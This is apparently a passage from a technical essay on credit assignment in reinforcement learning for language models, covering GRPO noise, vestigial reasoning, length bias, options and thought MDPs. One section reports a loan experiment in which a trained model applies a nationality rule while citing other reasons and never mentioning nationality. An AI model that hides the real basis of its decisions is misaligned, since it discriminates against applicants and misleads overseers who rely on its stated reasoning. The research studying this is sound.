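Without a good critic, noise in the gradient grows with the number of steps. Suppose one step out of $T$ decides the result. Its term in the gradient has a fixed size, but each of the other $T-1$ steps adds a term in its own direction, multiplied by the same reward. These irrelevant terms add up like a random walk, so their typical total grows with $\sqrt{T}$. That total is about ten times the size of one term for 100 steps and a hundred times for 10,000. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) illustrates this on a small scale with sequence tasks that reward a model only if its whole output is exactly right. GRPO without a KL penalty still got 66.6% of outputs wrong at length 7 and 92.5% at length 8, and it learned almost nothing at longer lengths. Adding the KL penalty helped considerably, but performance still fell steeply as the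 sequences grew.

### Four attempts at one repair

Suppose the agent tries the date repair four times and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the group-relative advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

Suppose also that both passing attempts and one failing attempt open with "Let me look at this carefully". The opening has no effect on the repair, but its advantages in this batch add up to $1+1-1=+1$, so the update makes it more likely. If the leap-year diagnosis also occurs in both passes and one failure, as it did in the earlier attempt B, its advantages add up to the same +1, and the batch provides no way to distinguish the diagnosis from the filler.

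Over many batches, training reinforces a useful diagnosis more than a filler phrase. If the policy uses the filler half the time, a group with two passes and two failures has 16 equally likely arrangements of the phrase. Five push its probability up, five push it down, and six leave it unchanged. After 100 such groups, the filler typically has a net push of about 10 in one direction or the other by chance, while a diagnosis with an average push of 0.5 per group has accumulated 50. Giving every step the same credit can therefore work, given enough attempts. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a consistent pattern in which outcome training moved models towards the kinds of reasoning that succeeded more often, while the success rate of each kind stayed about the same.

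The filler's average push is zero because of the baseline identity. If every possible next step leaves the chance of success unchanged, the expected reward behaves exactly like a baseline and multiplies a sum that is zero. This holds only if the step doesn't affect the result by any route, including through later reasoning, and an unsound step can easily affect it. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) sets out the formula for GRPO's advantage with right-or-wrong verdicts. The formula depends only on the rewards in the group, so a correct answer reached by guessing gets as much credit as one reached by sound reasoning. If guessing raises the chance of a right answer, the push towards guessing is systematic and more data won't remove it.

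Even where the condition holds, two things can change the probability of a useless step. One is sampling luck, which doesn't always average out. If the policy comes to open nearly every attempt with the same phrase, all four attempts in a group contain it and their advantages cancel. The batch then has no attempt without the phrase, so the phrase can persist.

Steps also share weights, so a gradient term that adjusts the probability of a phrase changes weights the model uses elsewhere. Suppose that writing "let me double-check" helps with arithmetic and makes no difference to questions about capital cities. On average, training on the capitals questions alone would make the phrase neither more nor less likely, but training on arithmetic makes it more likely, and the model may start double-checking capitals as well. This would happen even with infinitely many samples. Feedback spillover, in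 which training on the answer also changes the reasoning, is the same effect within one response.

### Does text outlive its use?

Training does not systematically make a step with no effect more or less common. Text that once helped a model can therefore persist after it stops helping, which is called *vestigial reasoning*. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* makes this argument and compares such text to organs that evolution has left behind. Early in training, writing something down may help the model reach a right answer, so training makes the text more common. Later the model may learn to get the answer in a single *forward pass* (one run through its layers) without using the text. Attempts with and without the text then do equally well, so the reward does not push the model to drop it.

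The essay also claims, more broadly, that reasoning survives if it was correlated with reward in the past, whether or not it caused the reward. The policy gradient supports a narrower version of this claim. The model samples each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. If a token never influenced the result, the gradient's average push on it is therefore zero, even if it appears in many successes. Such a token can still become more common through luck or shared weights.

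The main evidence is a toy loan task from *Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary experiments. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, to approve every Canadian applicant and reject every American one. The model wrote its reasoning before its recommendation, and the correctness reward depended only on the recommendation. After training, it followed the rule in about 99.5% of new cases, but it gave other reasons and never cited nationality. For example, when an applicant's expenses exceeded income by $1,090, the model called the deficit minor for a Canadian but treated it as a serious risk for an otherwise identical American.

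To test whether the trained model still needed its reasoning, one of the researchers forced it to answer immediately. Accuracy fell to 73.6% with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model kept roughly half to two thirds of its advantage over chance. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* takes this as support for the idea and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation.

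Another test on the same task suggests the opposite. The researchers took 1,200 cases in which the trace didn't mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the original trace, and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so when a trace was present, the recommendation mostly followed it rather than the prompt. Both results make sense if the model can apply the rule either through its reasoning or directly. The model could then partly do without its reasoning, but the reasoning would still have a substantial effect on the recommendation, so "vestigial" would be too strong a word.

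The loan experiments also show how the starting model affects which reasoning it uses after training. The researchers tried other rules, based on age, gender, occupation or income. After training, the model tended to cite the relevant attribute more if citing it had correlated with correct answers beforehand, and less if the correlation had been negative. The changes were mostly small, and a language model classified the reasoning, though it was sometimes unclear what counted as citing a reason.

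*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence beyond this one task. It introduces a measure of how much the reasoning tokens affect the final answer, and concludes that training on outcomes doesn't guarantee that they matter. The best-known case of unreadable reasoning traces is weaker evidence, because it turned out to be mostly a technical fault. According to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, switching DeepSeek-R1 to a different hosting company cut its average illegibility score from 4.3 to 2.3 and improved its answers. The researcher who reported the original finding accepted the correction.

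The argument's author and commenters also discussed its limits. A model can't work through a hard proof in one forward pass, so much of its written working must stay useful, although it might write twenty steps where it needs four. A penalty on length would probably remove most of the useless text. Even without such a penalty, attempts that run out of space or time score nothing, which somewhat discourages very long traces.

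### Length that comes from the arithmetic

The push on filler is zero if the algorithm follows the policy gradient exactly. Standard GRPO doesn't, because it divides each response's total by the response's number of tokens, so every token in a response of length $|o_i|$ gets $A_i/|o_i|$ instead of $A_i$.

In the four-attempt example, suppose both passing attempts are 800 tokens long and the failing attempt with the filler is 200. The filler's net push becomes $1/800+1/800-1/200=-0.0025$. It has changed from positive to negative, even though the phrase and the verdicts are the same.

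In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the effects of dividing each response's loss by its length. Among correct responses, short ones get a larger push per token, so the policy comes to favor brevity when it is right. Among incorrect responses, long ones get a smaller penalty per token, so it comes to favor length when it is wrong, even if the extra text does nothing for the answer. They also objected to dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. A problem that the model solves once in 16 tries has a standard deviation of 0.24, against 0.5 for one that it solves half the time, so the division scales up the harder problem's training signal about twice as much. Problems that are nearly always solved get the same boost.

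Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. They compared it with the original by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward began to level off. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on test problems, with no loss of accuracy.

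Given these results, the estimator may have caused some of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. It presumably didn't cause all of the growth, since responses also lengthened early in training under Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues also found that the base model behind R1-Zero already wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning.

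The same problem occurs in implementations of PPO, an older algorithm with a critic. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source versions, and all five divided by response length even though the published formula doesn't. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and finds that much of it comes from training on wrong answers. A model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared learning from successes with learning from failures and got the same result with the corrected estimator, so the length bias doesn't account for every difference between the two.

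PPO and GRPO also *clip* each update, which may favour text that the model already tends to write. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, say 20%. A token with a probability of 50% can then rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over whether this is enough to strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards are random. Some researchers used clipping to explain why random rewards had improved certain models. Others found no consistent improvement, and sometimes harm, and blamed the reported gains on flaws in the evaluations.

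### Finding the steps that mattered

The most direct way to estimate a step's value is to continue from it many times. Suppose the agent attempts the rest of the repair ten times from just before the leap-year diagnosis and succeeds three times, then ten times from just after it and succeeds eight times. The diagnosis gets an estimated credit of 0.5, the difference between the two success rates. With only ten tries from each point, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.19, but it is unbiased. VinePPO, a method for mathematical reasoning, replaces PPO's critic with estimates of this kind. Restarting is easy in mathematical reasoning because the state of the problem is just the text so far.

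Sampling continuations from every step takes many tokens. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1's responses to AIME problems average about 23,000 tokens. Splitting one such response into 100 steps and sampling ten continuations from each would take more than 11 million tokens, about 500 times as many as the original response. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) notes more generally that the computation needed for sampling grows with the number of places to estimate.

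A learned critic spreads this work over all of training, but long reasoning is hard for critics to evaluate. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, point out that a token-level critic has to judge unfinished thoughts and can give inconsistent credit to tokens in the same step. They review two fixes. VC-PPO trains the critic on the initial policy's responses before reinforcement learning starts, and passes the final reward back to earlier tokens without shrinking it. VAPO adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the response.

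Gao and colleagues' remedy is to split the reasoning into segments, cutting where the model is most uncertain about its next token. They use the critic to estimate values only at the cuts, and give all tokens in a segment the same advantage. They report higher accuracy and steadier training than with PPO or GRPO. Cutting at uncertain tokens makes sense if those are the places where the reasoning could have taken a different course. But a model can also be uncertain between two synonyms, when either choice would lead to the same reasoning.

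Other methods avoid generating anything new. Ielanskyi and colleagues insert a known correct answer after each segment and compute how probable the model finds it there. They do the same with a reference solution. A segment earns credit for raising these probabilities. This is fast, because the model only has to score existing text, but it undervalues segments that lead to a different valid solution. The researchers expect such cases to be rare in mathematics. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, alter tokens and measure the effect on the final answer, then shift the advantage towards the influential ones. A cheaper approximation based on gradients did about as well. (Process reward models, which grade the steps directly, are a further option.)

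All these methods need some attempts to succeed, but on hard problems every attempt may fail. Knowing where an attempt went wrong also doesn't supply a better step. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) show a 4-billion-parameter model its own failed attempt next to a reference solution, and ask it to find the first error and write a single corrected step. They tested this on 334 competition problems that the model had failed in all 128 tries.

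| Where the model continued from | Successful continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After the original error | 0.0713% | 29 of 334 |
| Just before the error | 0.0726% | 31 of 334 |
| After its own correction | 1.56% | 80 of 334 |
| After a correction written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 of 334 |

Deleting the error hardly helped, presumably because the model tended to go wrong again. Replacing the error raised the success rate about 22-fold. Most of that gain depended on the reference solution, so the method adds outside information as well as assigning credit.

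Yang and colleagues then trained the model to imitate the correct part of each attempt plus the correction, but not the continuation that followed. Including the continuation cut the number of training problems the model could later solve from 202 to 111 out of 235, perhaps because it narrowed the range of solutions the model would try. After a further 400 steps of ordinary GRPO, the model scored nearly 14 points higher than the original on 40 olympiad-level problems, and about 10 points higher on average across four benchmarks.

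### Which turn, and which tokens within it?

Zhang explains that the problem has two parts for agents, because an algorithm has to find the turn that mattered and then the tokens that mattered within that turn. The agents with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt produced or read about 2,000 tokens per turn. Even after correctly identifying the decisive turn, an algorithm would still have to search a passage as long as many complete solutions to school mathematics problems.

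Jung and colleagues use a method called PROVER to choose which turns to test. A language-model judge compares successful and failed attempts and proposes a short run of turns that may have made the difference. The algorithm then restores the environment to its states before and after those turns and samples new continuations from both. If the continuations from the later state succeed more often, the agent's tokens in those turns get a bonus on top of their GRPO advantage. The judge only proposes which turns to test, so a bad guess wastes computation but doesn't directly set the credit. On household tasks, online shopping and search, PROVER improved on GRPO's average score by a relative 9.91% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.12% for a 4-billion-parameter one. It also beat a version of GRPO with the same budget of extra attempts.

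PROVER gives the same bonus to every token the agent wrote in the chosen turns, so it doesn't identify which of those tokens mattered. It also discards negative estimates. Because the estimates are noisy, a run of turns with no real effect will sometimes get a bonus but never a penalty, so on average it gets a small undeserved bonus.

Restoring the environment matters because the text of an attempt may not contain enough information to assign credit. Zhang proves this with a small example, adapted here to a server with a hidden fault. Suppose an agent restarts the server in half of its attempts, exactly when the fault is present, and every attempt succeeds. The restarts may have rescued attempts that would otherwise have failed, in which case restarting has a positive average effect. But the records fit equally well if the restarts made no difference in those attempts and would have ruined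 the others, in which case the average effect is negative. We cannot tell which explanation is true, however much text we collect from these attempts. An experimenter who can return the server to its earlier state, including the fault, can find out by trying both choices. This is often impossible with a live website or someone else's database.

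## When does it pay a model to think before it acts?

The noise in a training signal grows with the number of decisions that a single reward covers, so an agent that makes fewer, longer decisions should be easier to train. We can treat a block of reasoning as one such decision, in which the model starts to think, writes perhaps several hundred tokens, and then goes back to acting. We can then compare the value of the block with the value of acting immediately.

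### Behaviour that lasts several steps

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). The agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, which depends only on the old state and the action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added courses of action that can last longer than one step, which they called *options*. An option $\omega$ consists of

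- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option,
- a policy $\pi_\omega$, which picks actions while the option runs, and
- a termination function $\beta_\omega(s)$, the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state $s$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.)

One example of an option is opening a door. The agent can start this option only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends once the door is open. An ordinary action is also an option, which always ends after one step. Whenever an option ends, a *policy over options* chooses the next one.

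An agent that chooses only among options, and runs each to its end, faces a *semi-Markov decision process*. It differs from an MDP in that the time between one decision and the next can vary. If an option lasts $k$ steps and ends in state $s_k$, its value is

$$Q(s,\omega)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_k+\gamma^k V(s_k)\big],$$

where $V(s_k)$ is the value of choosing afresh at the end. The discount $\gamma^k$ makes a slow option worth less than a fast one that ends in the same place.

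Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the benefit in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. When the agent planned with single moves, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round of planning. When it planned with options that took it to a room's exits, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. Options help an agent find a good policy faster, but they don't raise the best score it can reach, because an agent choosing single actions can eventually do just as well.

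For a reasoning model, the thinking option can start wherever the model is able to begin a block of reasoning. Its policy gives the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, and its termination function is the probability of writing the marker that closes the block. The world stays in state $s$ throughout and no reward arrives. Only the model's own state changes, from $m$ to $m_k$, as the text that it will condition on grows. All the rewards in the equation above are then zero, which leaves

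$$Q(s,m,\text{think})=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^k V(s,m_k)\big].$$

This also gives a test for when to stop. Let $W(m)$ be the model's expected reward if it stops thinking and acts now. Another $j$ steps of thinking are worthwhile if $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^j W(m_j)]$ is larger than $W(m)$. For the agent repairing the date function, $W$ is the chance of a correct repair, which the leap-year diagnosis raised.

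### Options that end too soon, or never

Sutton and colleagues wrote the options for their four rooms by hand. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how an agent can learn both the behaviour and the endings from the task's reward. Suppose option $\omega$ is running when the agent arrives in state $s$. The value of the situation is

$$U(\omega,s)=\big(1-\beta_\omega(s)\big)\,Q(s,\omega)+\beta_\omega(s)\,V(s).$$

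Differentiating with respect to $\beta_\omega(s)$ gives $V(s)-Q(s,\omega) = -A(s,\omega)$, where $A$ is the advantage of continuing with $\omega$ over choosing again. Training therefore makes stopping more likely where the advantage is negative and less likely where it is positive.

This rule favors ending options early. If the agent always picks the best option when it chooses afresh, then $V(s)$ equals the highest option value, and the current option's advantage is at most zero. Training can then push an option to end sooner but never to last longer. Agents sometimes pick at random, which gives the best option a slightly positive advantage, but apparently not enough to correct the bias. Bacon and colleagues saw their options get shorter over time in Atari games. They thought this was unsurprising, since single actions are enough to solve any MDP, and they countered it by adding 0.01 to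 every advantage.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, justified that small number. Choosing takes computation, so they penalise the agent by a *deliberation cost* $\eta$ each time it ends an option and has to choose again. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at every step, the penalty per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\eta$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.02$, the penalty per step is 0.02 for an option that always ends after one step and about 0.002 for one that continues 90% of the time. In the training rule, $A$ becomes $A+\eta$, so training favours keeping an option unless it is more than $\eta$ worse than choosing again.

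In Harb and colleagues' Atari experiments, the probability of ending an option soon rose to 100% when there was no deliberation cost. With the cost, an agent playing Amidar, a game set in a grid of paths, kept one option along each stretch of path and ended it at intersections. Scores also improved at the better settings. At $\eta=0.02$, with only the immediate cost counted, they rose from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. But when future costs were counted too, the results were erratic, and one setting scored 0 in Hero. The right size for $\eta$ depends on the size of a game's rewards, so someone has to tune it.

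Options can fail in the opposite way as well, with one option running for most of the episode. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs*, who model a language model's hidden reasoning steps as options, blame both failures on uneven training. Options that happen to earn reward early get most of the updates, and the policy settles before it has tried much else. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, produced both failures in a version of the four rooms, using different charges for ending an option:

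| Charge for ending an option | Steps per option | Endings per episode | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 17.1 | 26.6 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 30.2 |
| Higher for short options | 27.3 | 1.6 | 68.7 |
| Value lost by switching | 3.0 | 6.7 | 19.1 |

The charge in the third row falls as an option gets longer, so the agent learned to stay with each option, and its routes became more than twice as long as with no charge. Ammoura and colleagues propose the method in the last row, which sets the charge to the gap in value between the current option and its best alternative, or to zero if an alternative is at least as good. They tested it in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, and moved the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, the agent reached the new goal 52% of the time, against 18% with a fixed charge and 15% with the duration-based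 one. I'd treat those percentages as rough, because each method had only ten runs and the results varied widely from run to run.

Ammoura and colleagues also show why an agent can't learn the size of the penalty by maximising its total reward. Any penalty lowers the total, so the agent would set the penalty to zero. They had to train it separately to match the gap in value.

In some systems, switching causes a physical delay. Mixture-of-experts language models contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The model gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of the 32 experts in each layer, and the chosen set changes at almost every token. If the experts don't all fit in fast memory, the computer has to wait while new ones load. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) treats a set of permitted experts as an option and adds a small controller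 to each layer, with a deliberation cost that penalises changing the set. The rate of switching fell from over 50% of tokens to below 5%, and the model kept up to 90% of its original accuracy on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The penalty was enough to reorganise a part of the computation that no judge sees.

Harb and colleagues assume that choosing an option takes a lot of computation and carrying it out takes almost none, so they penalize switching, which favours long options. When the option is a block of reasoning, most of the computation goes into carrying it out. A penalty for each block would make the model reason less often but wouldn't limit how long each block runs. To discourage long blocks, the penalty has to apply to each token.

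### Why would training select steps that earn nothing?

If single actions are enough to solve any MDP, it is puzzling that a model ever learns to think by trial and error. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) study this with what they call a *thought MDP*, which adds to an ordinary MDP a set of thought states, a set of thought actions, and a rule for how each thought action changes the thought state. At every step the agent either acts, which changes only the world and may earn a reward, or thinks, which changes only the thought state and earns no reward.

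For a language model, the environment state is the query plus the text that counts towards the answer, and the thought state is the rest of what it has written. Hanna and Corrado assume that a thought action always has the same effect in the same situation, that the agent can reach some positive reward from anywhere, and that the same discount $\gamma<1$ applies to thinking and acting. They also rule out negative rewards, because an agent that lost a point for every movement could put off the loss by thinking forever.

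Their first result is that an optimal policy never thinks. Suppose a policy thinks $k$ times in state $s$ and then starts to act from thought state $m_k$. Its value is $\gamma^k v(s,m_k)$. But the thought state doesn't affect the world or the rewards, so the agent could take the same actions straight away and collect the larger value $v(s,m_k)$, which means the original policy wasn't optimal.

Training doesn't jump to the optimum, though. Hanna and Corrado analyse *policy iteration*, an idealised form of learning that repeats two operations. It works out the value $v_\pi$ of the current policy everywhere, and then changes each choice to whichever step looks best if the agent follows the current policy afterwards. Thinking in thought state $m$ leads to some $m'$ and is worth $\gamma v_\pi(s,m')$. Policy iteration will replace an action with this thought only if it beats every action, including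 the current one, whose value is $v_\pi(s,m)$. Therefore

$$v_\pi(s,m) < \gamma\, v_\pi(s,m') < v_\pi(s,m').$$

So training selects a thought only when the policy already does better from $m'$ than from $m$. The thought moves the agent to a part of its existing policy that works better, without adding a new skill. Hanna and Corrado describe this as improving the policy for the current situation alone. If training selects several thoughts in a row, each must lead to a state from which the policy does better than from the one before. The thinking ends when one more step would raise the value by less than discounting reduces it.

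They illustrate this with a corridor of ten cells and two thought states. Initially, the agent walks away from the goal in the first thought state and towards it in the second. After one round of policy iteration, the agent had learned to switch to the second thought state and then walk. After four rounds, it walked directly when it was near the goal but still switched first when it was far away. After ten, it walked directly from everywhere, as the first result predicts. Thinking helped only until the agent had copied the good behaviour into its first thought state.

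In real training, the agent also has to succeed at least once before it can learn from success. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be lower bounds on its chance of reaching the goal without thinking and after a useful thought, and let $p_c$ be a lower bound on its chance of having that thought. Hanna and Corrado prove that thinking lowers an upper bound on the difficulty of the task if $p_c\,p_1>p_0$. A model that starts 30% of its attempts with a useful thought, and succeeds in half of those, meets this condition if it succeeds only 5% of the time without thinking. A model that never thinks unprompted doesn't meet it, however useful its thoughts would be.

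The theorem also suggests that the chatbot in the earlier *Thinking LLMs* experiment would probably have learned to stop thinking if it could, because its hidden thoughts at first made it worse. But the prompt required thoughts in every attempt, and training eventually made them useful.

### Adding numbers and crossing a grid

Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the theorem's condition by asking 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers. In one version, the model had to give the sum immediately. In the other, the researchers wrote the running totals into the prompt, so the model only had to add the fifth number to the total of the first four. Each model got 1,000 problems of each kind.

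| Model | Correct at once | Correct after running totals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.9% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.9% | 91.5% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 0.3% | 28.5% |

All 11 models did much better with the running totals. The result confirms that a good thought state can greatly help an unchanged policy. But the researchers supplied the totals, and they were correct, so most of the addition was already done. A model that had to write its own totals would sometimes get them wrong. The test therefore measures how much a good thought state helps, but not how likely a model is to reach one. Hanna and Corrado didn't go on to train these models.

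They did train an agent on a smaller task, in a five-by-five grid. The agent can move, or it can output the letter A, B or C, which has no effect on the grid. First they trained a transformer to imitate a player that wandered between two corners. The player output A before heading for the lower right corner and B before heading for the upper left, and it often switched to the other corner on the way. Then they used reinforcement learning to teach the model the new task of going to the lower right corner and then the upper left, with a reward of 1 for completing both parts.

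The pretrained agent that could output letters learned much faster than the others. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, with or without letters. A pretrained agent that couldn't output letters began to learn slowly, which surprised the researchers at first, but its movements could do the same job as letters. After two or three moves down in a row, the model tended to keep heading for the lower right corner, as though it had output A. An action can therefore work partly as a thought when the model conditions on its own history.

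About 30% of the successful agent's steps were letters at the start of training, but the share fell and settled at about 15%. The shortest successful episodes take 14 steps, so 15% is about two letters per episode. This matches the behavior of a trained agent, which output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second. Training removed the letters that did nothing and kept the two that the agent relied on. It did not reach the policy that is optimal according to the first result, which would walk the same route without any letters.

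Thoughts of this kind resemble options, since each letter sets off behaviour that lasts several steps. Hanna and Corrado point out that in the options framework, an agent chooses an option and takes its first action in one time step. In a thought MDP this takes at least two steps, one to change the thought state and one to act, and it may take many more if the agent can't reach the right thought state directly. Changing course therefore takes extra time even without an explicit penalty, and they suggest the thought MDP as an alternative to options with a deliberation cost.

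### How much thinking is worth it?

Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time if it answers at once and 90% of the time after thinking, and each step multiplies the value of a success by 0.99. Thinking for $k$ steps pays if

$$0.9\times 0.99^k > 0.4, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k<\frac{\ln(0.4/0.9)}{\ln 0.99}\approx 80.7.$$

So thinking is worthwhile for up to 80 steps. With a discount of 0.999, the limit is about 810 steps. DeepSeek-R1's average AIME response is about 23,000 tokens, and thinking for that long would be worthwhile for the same improvement only if the discount were above 0.99996.

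At the break-even point, the net benefit of thinking has fallen to zero, so the best place to stop comes earlier. Suppose the chance of success after $k$ steps is $0.9-0.5e^{-k/20}$, which rises quickly from 0.4 and then levels off just below 0.9.

| Steps of thinking | Chance of success | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

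The value peaks at 24 steps. After that, each step raises the chance of success by less than about 1% of its current level, so the gain no longer makes up for the discount of about 1% per step. A model that stops there is somewhat less accurate than it would be if it thought longer.

These figures discount a thinking step as much as an action. If ten thoughts take as long as one action, Hanna and Corrado's suggestion would be to discount each thought by $\gamma^{1/10}$, which raises the limit from 80 steps to about 800. The figures also depend on the world staying the same while the agent thinks. It does in text and board games but not for a car in traffic, where the situation may get worse in the meantime and $W$ can fall even as the reasoning improves.

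When $\gamma$ is 1, however, as it normally is for reasoning traces, thinking increases the expected return whenever it raises the chance of success at all, and 80 steps and 8,000 steps are equally good if they lead to the same chance. The proof that an optimal policy never thinks also fails, because taking the same actions sooner no longer increases the return, so optimal policies can differ in whether they think. The length of the reasoning then depends on other things, such as limits on response length and the biases in standard GRPO.

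Developers can restore a preference for shorter reasoning by subtracting a small penalty from the reward for every token, although this may also make the reasoning harder to read. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, raising the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.9 would justify up to 500 extra tokens. With GRPO, however, the size of the penalty can stop mattering. If all 16 attempts at a problem pass, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, which scales them up to the usual size whether the penalty was 0.001 or 0.00001. On problems that the model always solves, even a tiny penalty therefore pushes towards shorter reasoning as strongly as a larger one would.

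### What a single pass can't do

The claim that optimal policies don't think rests on one step in the proof, where the agent skips the thinking and immediately takes the actions it would have taken afterward. This is always possible if the policy is a table with a separate entry for every situation, but a neural network has to work out the right action in a single forward pass, which it may not be able to do.

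A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do one after another before it produces the next token. Imagine a puzzle that starts with a number and changes it 1,000 times, where each change depends on the result of the last and there is no shortcut. A network with 24 layers can't follow the whole chain in one pass. It can do one change per token, though, if it writes down each result and reads it back. The best policy that this network can represent therefore thinks, and would go on thinking however long we trained it. (Looped models, which repeat their layers, can do more steps before they write anything.)

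The same break-even calculation applies, but if 0.4 is now the best the network could ever do in one pass, and 0.9 the best it can do with reasoning, thinking will always be worthwhile. In the ten-cell corridor, the agent could eventually learn to do without thinking.

The addition results fit this account but don't prove it. Among the Qwen models, accuracy without running totals fell from 7.2% for the smallest to 0.9% for the largest, so a bigger network didn't help by itself. But nobody trained these models to add five numbers in one pass, and some might have learned to with training. Hanna and Corrado also argue that an agent lacks the capacity to store a ready answer to every task it may meet, and that thinking could let it reuse the skills it has.

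The loan model from the previous section, by contrast, could partly do without its reasoning because its rule was simple enough. Most tasks presumably contain some work that a model can do in a single pass and some that requires reasoning. A discount or a length penalty favors moving as much work as possible into the single pass, while the rest has to stay in the reasoning.

### Choosing goals inside the network

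The letters in the grid were useful because pretraining had linked each one to a behaviour. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues looked for such behaviours inside a network and trained a controller to activate them, a method they named *internal RL*.

The researchers began with two navigation tasks, one on a grid and one in a physics simulator, where the agent controls the joints of a four-legged robot called the ant. In both, the agent must visit coloured places in a given order and avoid walls. They trained sequence models to predict the next action of expert agents, without giving the models the experts' goals. Even so, a simple linear classifier could identify the current goal from the grid model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers. The researchers could also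 set the goal by altering the activations near the middle of the network. Each fixed alteration made the model head for one goal, and applying several in the right order let it solve longer tasks than any in the training data.

For those first experiments the team used labels for the goals. They then froze the model and trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to find the goals by itself. At each step it proposes a code $\tilde z_t$ for a new alteration, and a gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 decides how much of the proposal to accept:

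$$z_t=\beta_t\,\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}.$$

When the gate is near 0, the old code stays in use. When it is near 1, a new code replaces it, so the gate acts as a termination function. The metacontroller learned by predicting the experts' actions, and during this stage it could see the whole sequence, including future steps. A penalty limited how much information its codes could carry. Although switching was not penalised, the gate learned to stay near 0 and to rise when the expert changed goals.

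In the last stage, a new policy chooses the codes without looking ahead, and reinforcement learning trains only that policy. The frozen model counts as part of the environment. The agent gets a single reward, and only if it visits all the places in the right order, in combinations it hasn't seen before.

The team tried ordinary fine-tuning by applying a version of GRPO to the pretrained model. The model varied its individual movements but never tried new sequences of goals. It succeeded only about once in a million attempts, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Internal RL reached a high success rate on both tasks, while GRPO and the other methods tested failed to learn within a million episodes.

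For one of those other methods, the researchers trained a metacontroller whose gate was always open, so it chose a new code at every step. It also started with a high success rate, but it didn't improve. Acting through the model's internal goals was apparently enough to find some successes. Learning from them also required each choice to last, so that there were only a few decisions to credit for the final reward.

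Another comparison shows that success depended heavily on freezing the model. When the team trained the model and the metacontroller together, the success rate stayed close to zero. The gate usually opened once at the start and never again, which is the failure where one option lasts the whole episode. The frozen model already had separate behaviours for separate goals, so the metacontroller could switch between them. Similarly, under Hanna and Corrado's theorem, a thought can be worthwhile only if a better sub-policy already exists.

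Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their tasks were highly controlled. Each task was a chain of separate goals, and the experts in the training data had pursued those goals one at a time. Mathematical reasoning may not divide into separate goals so neatly. The researchers name reasoning in language models as a promising next place to try the method, but they haven't yet shown that it works there.

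## How are the denoising steps behind a robot's action trained from the result?

Internal RL worked because each internal choice lasted for many movements. In many robots the ratio is reversed, and each short burst of movement takes 20 or even 100 internal steps. These robots run a *diffusion policy*, a diffusion model whose output is a movement.

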